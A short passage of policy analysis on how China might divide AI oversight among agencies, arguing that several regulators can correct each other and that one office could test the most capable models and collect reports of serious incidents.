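Agencies can also correct each other. If the CAC had been able to ignore everyone else in 2023, it might have kept its unworkable first draft. An AI office run by industrial planners could make the opposite mistake and approve a dangerous model because a competitor was about to release one. When several agencies are involved, one of them is more likely to object, provided it has access to the model and a way to be heard.

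Most of these benefits come from dividing up the many different uses of AI among regulators. The worst gaps concern a few very capable models and the handful of companies that train them. Beijing could therefore put one office in charge of testing those models and collecting reports of serious incidents, and leave hospitals, banks and factories to the regulators that already supervise them. It would have to choose one institute over its rivals and make developers give it access, but it would not have to decide which body is in charge of AI as a whole.
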